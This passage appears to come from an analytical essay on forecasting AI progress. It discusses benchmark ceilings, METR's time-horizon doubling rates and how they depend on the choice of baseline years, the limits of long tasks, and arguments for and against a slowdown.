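Forecasts of installed solar capacity are much better candidates for correction than forecasts of benchmark scores, because capacity has no nearby ceiling and the same publishers have forecast it for decades. A fixed multiplier can still fail badly. The IEA's 2021 forecast for 2022 was two-thirds of the solar capacity installed that year, which suggests multiplying its forecasts by 1.5. In October 2025 it forecast slightly under 600 GW for 2026. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives nearly 900 GW, but SolarPower Europe's central estimate for 2026 is now 611 GW.

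A benchmark score has a ceiling, which in practice may be below 100% if some of the problems are faulty. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved 87% of the problems, slightly less than the median forecast for the best single model. If the practical ceiling is 90% and we measure each score as a fraction of it, the share that the forecast covered rises from 1.44 to 1.92. RE-Bench scores aren't percentages, but Epoch AI puts the highest possible average at 1.82. Some respondents forecast more than that, apparently without considering the limit.

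Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are harder still to correct. It hasn't happened yet, so there are no past outcomes to check forecasts against, and people define it differently. Forecasters can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about the date. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who had a median date of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmark progress tracks progress towards human-level AI, so raising both their benchmark forecasts would do little to resolve it.

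Forecast dates can also depend heavily on one assumption that past data hardly constrain. The AI Futures Project's model includes a number for how much harder or easier each further doubling of the time horizon becomes. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, points out that changing this number can move the forecast arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. That range is much wider than any correction we could learn from old benchmark forecasts.

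### Which years to extrapolate

Moving a forecast closer to "the trend" also requires deciding which years define the trend. METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January update, METR (2026) gave different doubling times for different starting years. The table projects each of them forward from 5.3 hours, the time horizon the update gives for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model. A working month is 167 hours.

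| Models released since | Doubling time | Horizon two years later | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 70 hours | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 250 hours | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1,570 hours | 1.2 years |

The forecasts for two years later differ by a factor of 22, although all three start from the same model. Someone who calls the first forecast too conservative and someone who calls the third reckless may both say they are just extending the data.

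The data since 2024 may reflect a lasting change in how companies train their models. But they cover few models, and in the back-test of technology costs, discarding older data made forecasts worse on average. The estimated doubling time since 2024 also depends on the tasks used. It was 109 days with METR's earlier set and is 89 days with the new one. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend became steeper partly because the estimates for older models fell.

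Errors in the horizons themselves affect the slope less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about eight months at the slow rate and three and a half months at the fast one.

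An error that affects only long tasks would be worse, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people. Defining the event as a horizon of a working year instead of a month would also make the date later, by almost two years at the slow rate and by more than ten months at the fast one.

The result of METR's study of Anthropic also depends on the period used for comparison. The study compares recent progress with the years up to October 2025, and METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The choice of models also matters. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, but that line includes three internal models better than any the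 public has seen. As thezvi concedes, one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump and otherwise no change in pace.

### Where the tasks run out

A time horizon also becomes less reliable as models approach the longest tasks in the test. METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the task length rises. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, then

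$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

where $\beta$ determines how fast success falls off. To estimate $h$ well, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those.

In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) adds that no task takes more than 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the long end of the curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The change improved the model's results, but with no short failures to fit, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. The lengths of the longest tasks are also likely to be overestimated, because an extreme value in noisy data is usually partly error.

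Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration early in the year could be real or a statistical artefact. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses. The 1,570-hour forecast in the table is for tasks more than fifty times as long as the longest one METR used. It isn't clear what success would mean at that length, because most projects that take people months involve working with others, and METR's tasks are all self-contained.

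METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models do worse when a task calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the results useful.

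### Benchmark tasks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He relies partly on internal OpenAI data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

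Using these figures in METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon on this work of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is far below METR's figures for the best models, as Naam argues, but the horizon still doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's own trends. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon that rose from about 13 minutes to 16. This fits Naam's observation that reliable performance has improved much more slowly, although it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

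Anyone who plans to correct an AI forecast has to decide which tasks the forecast covers, because time horizons differ greatly between fields. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks. A forecast of performance on software benchmarks could therefore be too low while a forecast of office work based on the same benchmarks is too high.

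### What could slow the trend

The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 because of the cost of reinforcement learning, which produced much recent progress. In this kind of training, a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Ord estimates that by October 2025 companies had increased the computing power used for it about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They could do this because they had started from almost nothing. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which nobody will be able to afford in the foreseeable future.

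For now, METR's study suggests the opposite. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research, and rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It found no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. Fast progress in 2026 doesn't refute Ord, because he expected only a slight slowdown that year. He also thought that time horizons might keep rising because companies use more computing power on each task, which the measure doesn't account for.

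Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that we don't know whether the curves will continue. Both points are fair, but the second applies to every trend and doesn't help anyone choose a date. Fitting an S-shaped curve doesn't help either because, as METR explains, early data from such a curve look exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

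*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticized straight-line forecasts of AI, but in 2026 its author added that this criticism now looked wrong. This is one person's judgement after a year of fast progress, and a slow year could lead defenders of extrapolation to retract their views too.

### Checks for a reader

A reader can start by comparing a forecast with one that assumes no change and one that continues the trend. When the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast for 2030 was eight hours. No change would leave it at 1.5 hours, while doubling every seven months would bring it to over 200 hours by the middle of 2030. On a logarithmic scale, the expert forecast includes only about a third of the trend's growth, so a reader should look for a reason to expect such a sharp slowdown.

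Earlier versions of a forecast can show whether the forecasters keep revising it in the same direction. If they have already changed their method, their old errors are a poor guide to new ones.

A forecast that the trend will slow should explain what would slow it and roughly when. Ord's argument about training costs is specific enough for later data to count against it, unlike the claim that "progress can't go on like this." A forecast that the trend will speed up also needs a mechanism, such as AI doing more of the research, and some evidence that this mechanism is already working.

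Past lag is a reason to consider widening a forecast's range before shifting the forecast itself. In the six benchmark forecasts discussed above (MATH, MMLU and the four from the 2025 survey), outcomes were higher than forecast by an average of 0.58 in log-odds. Without MATH, the average falls to 0.30, so the case for a shift depends heavily on one result. The typical error, ignoring direction, was about 1 in log-odds. For a forecast of 40%, the average shift would give 54%, while a range of one typical error each way runs from about 20% to 64%. The wider range allows for another large underestimate without assuming that one will happen. A shift makes more sense once the same method has missed in the same direction on several separate outcomes and someone has found the step that causes the error.
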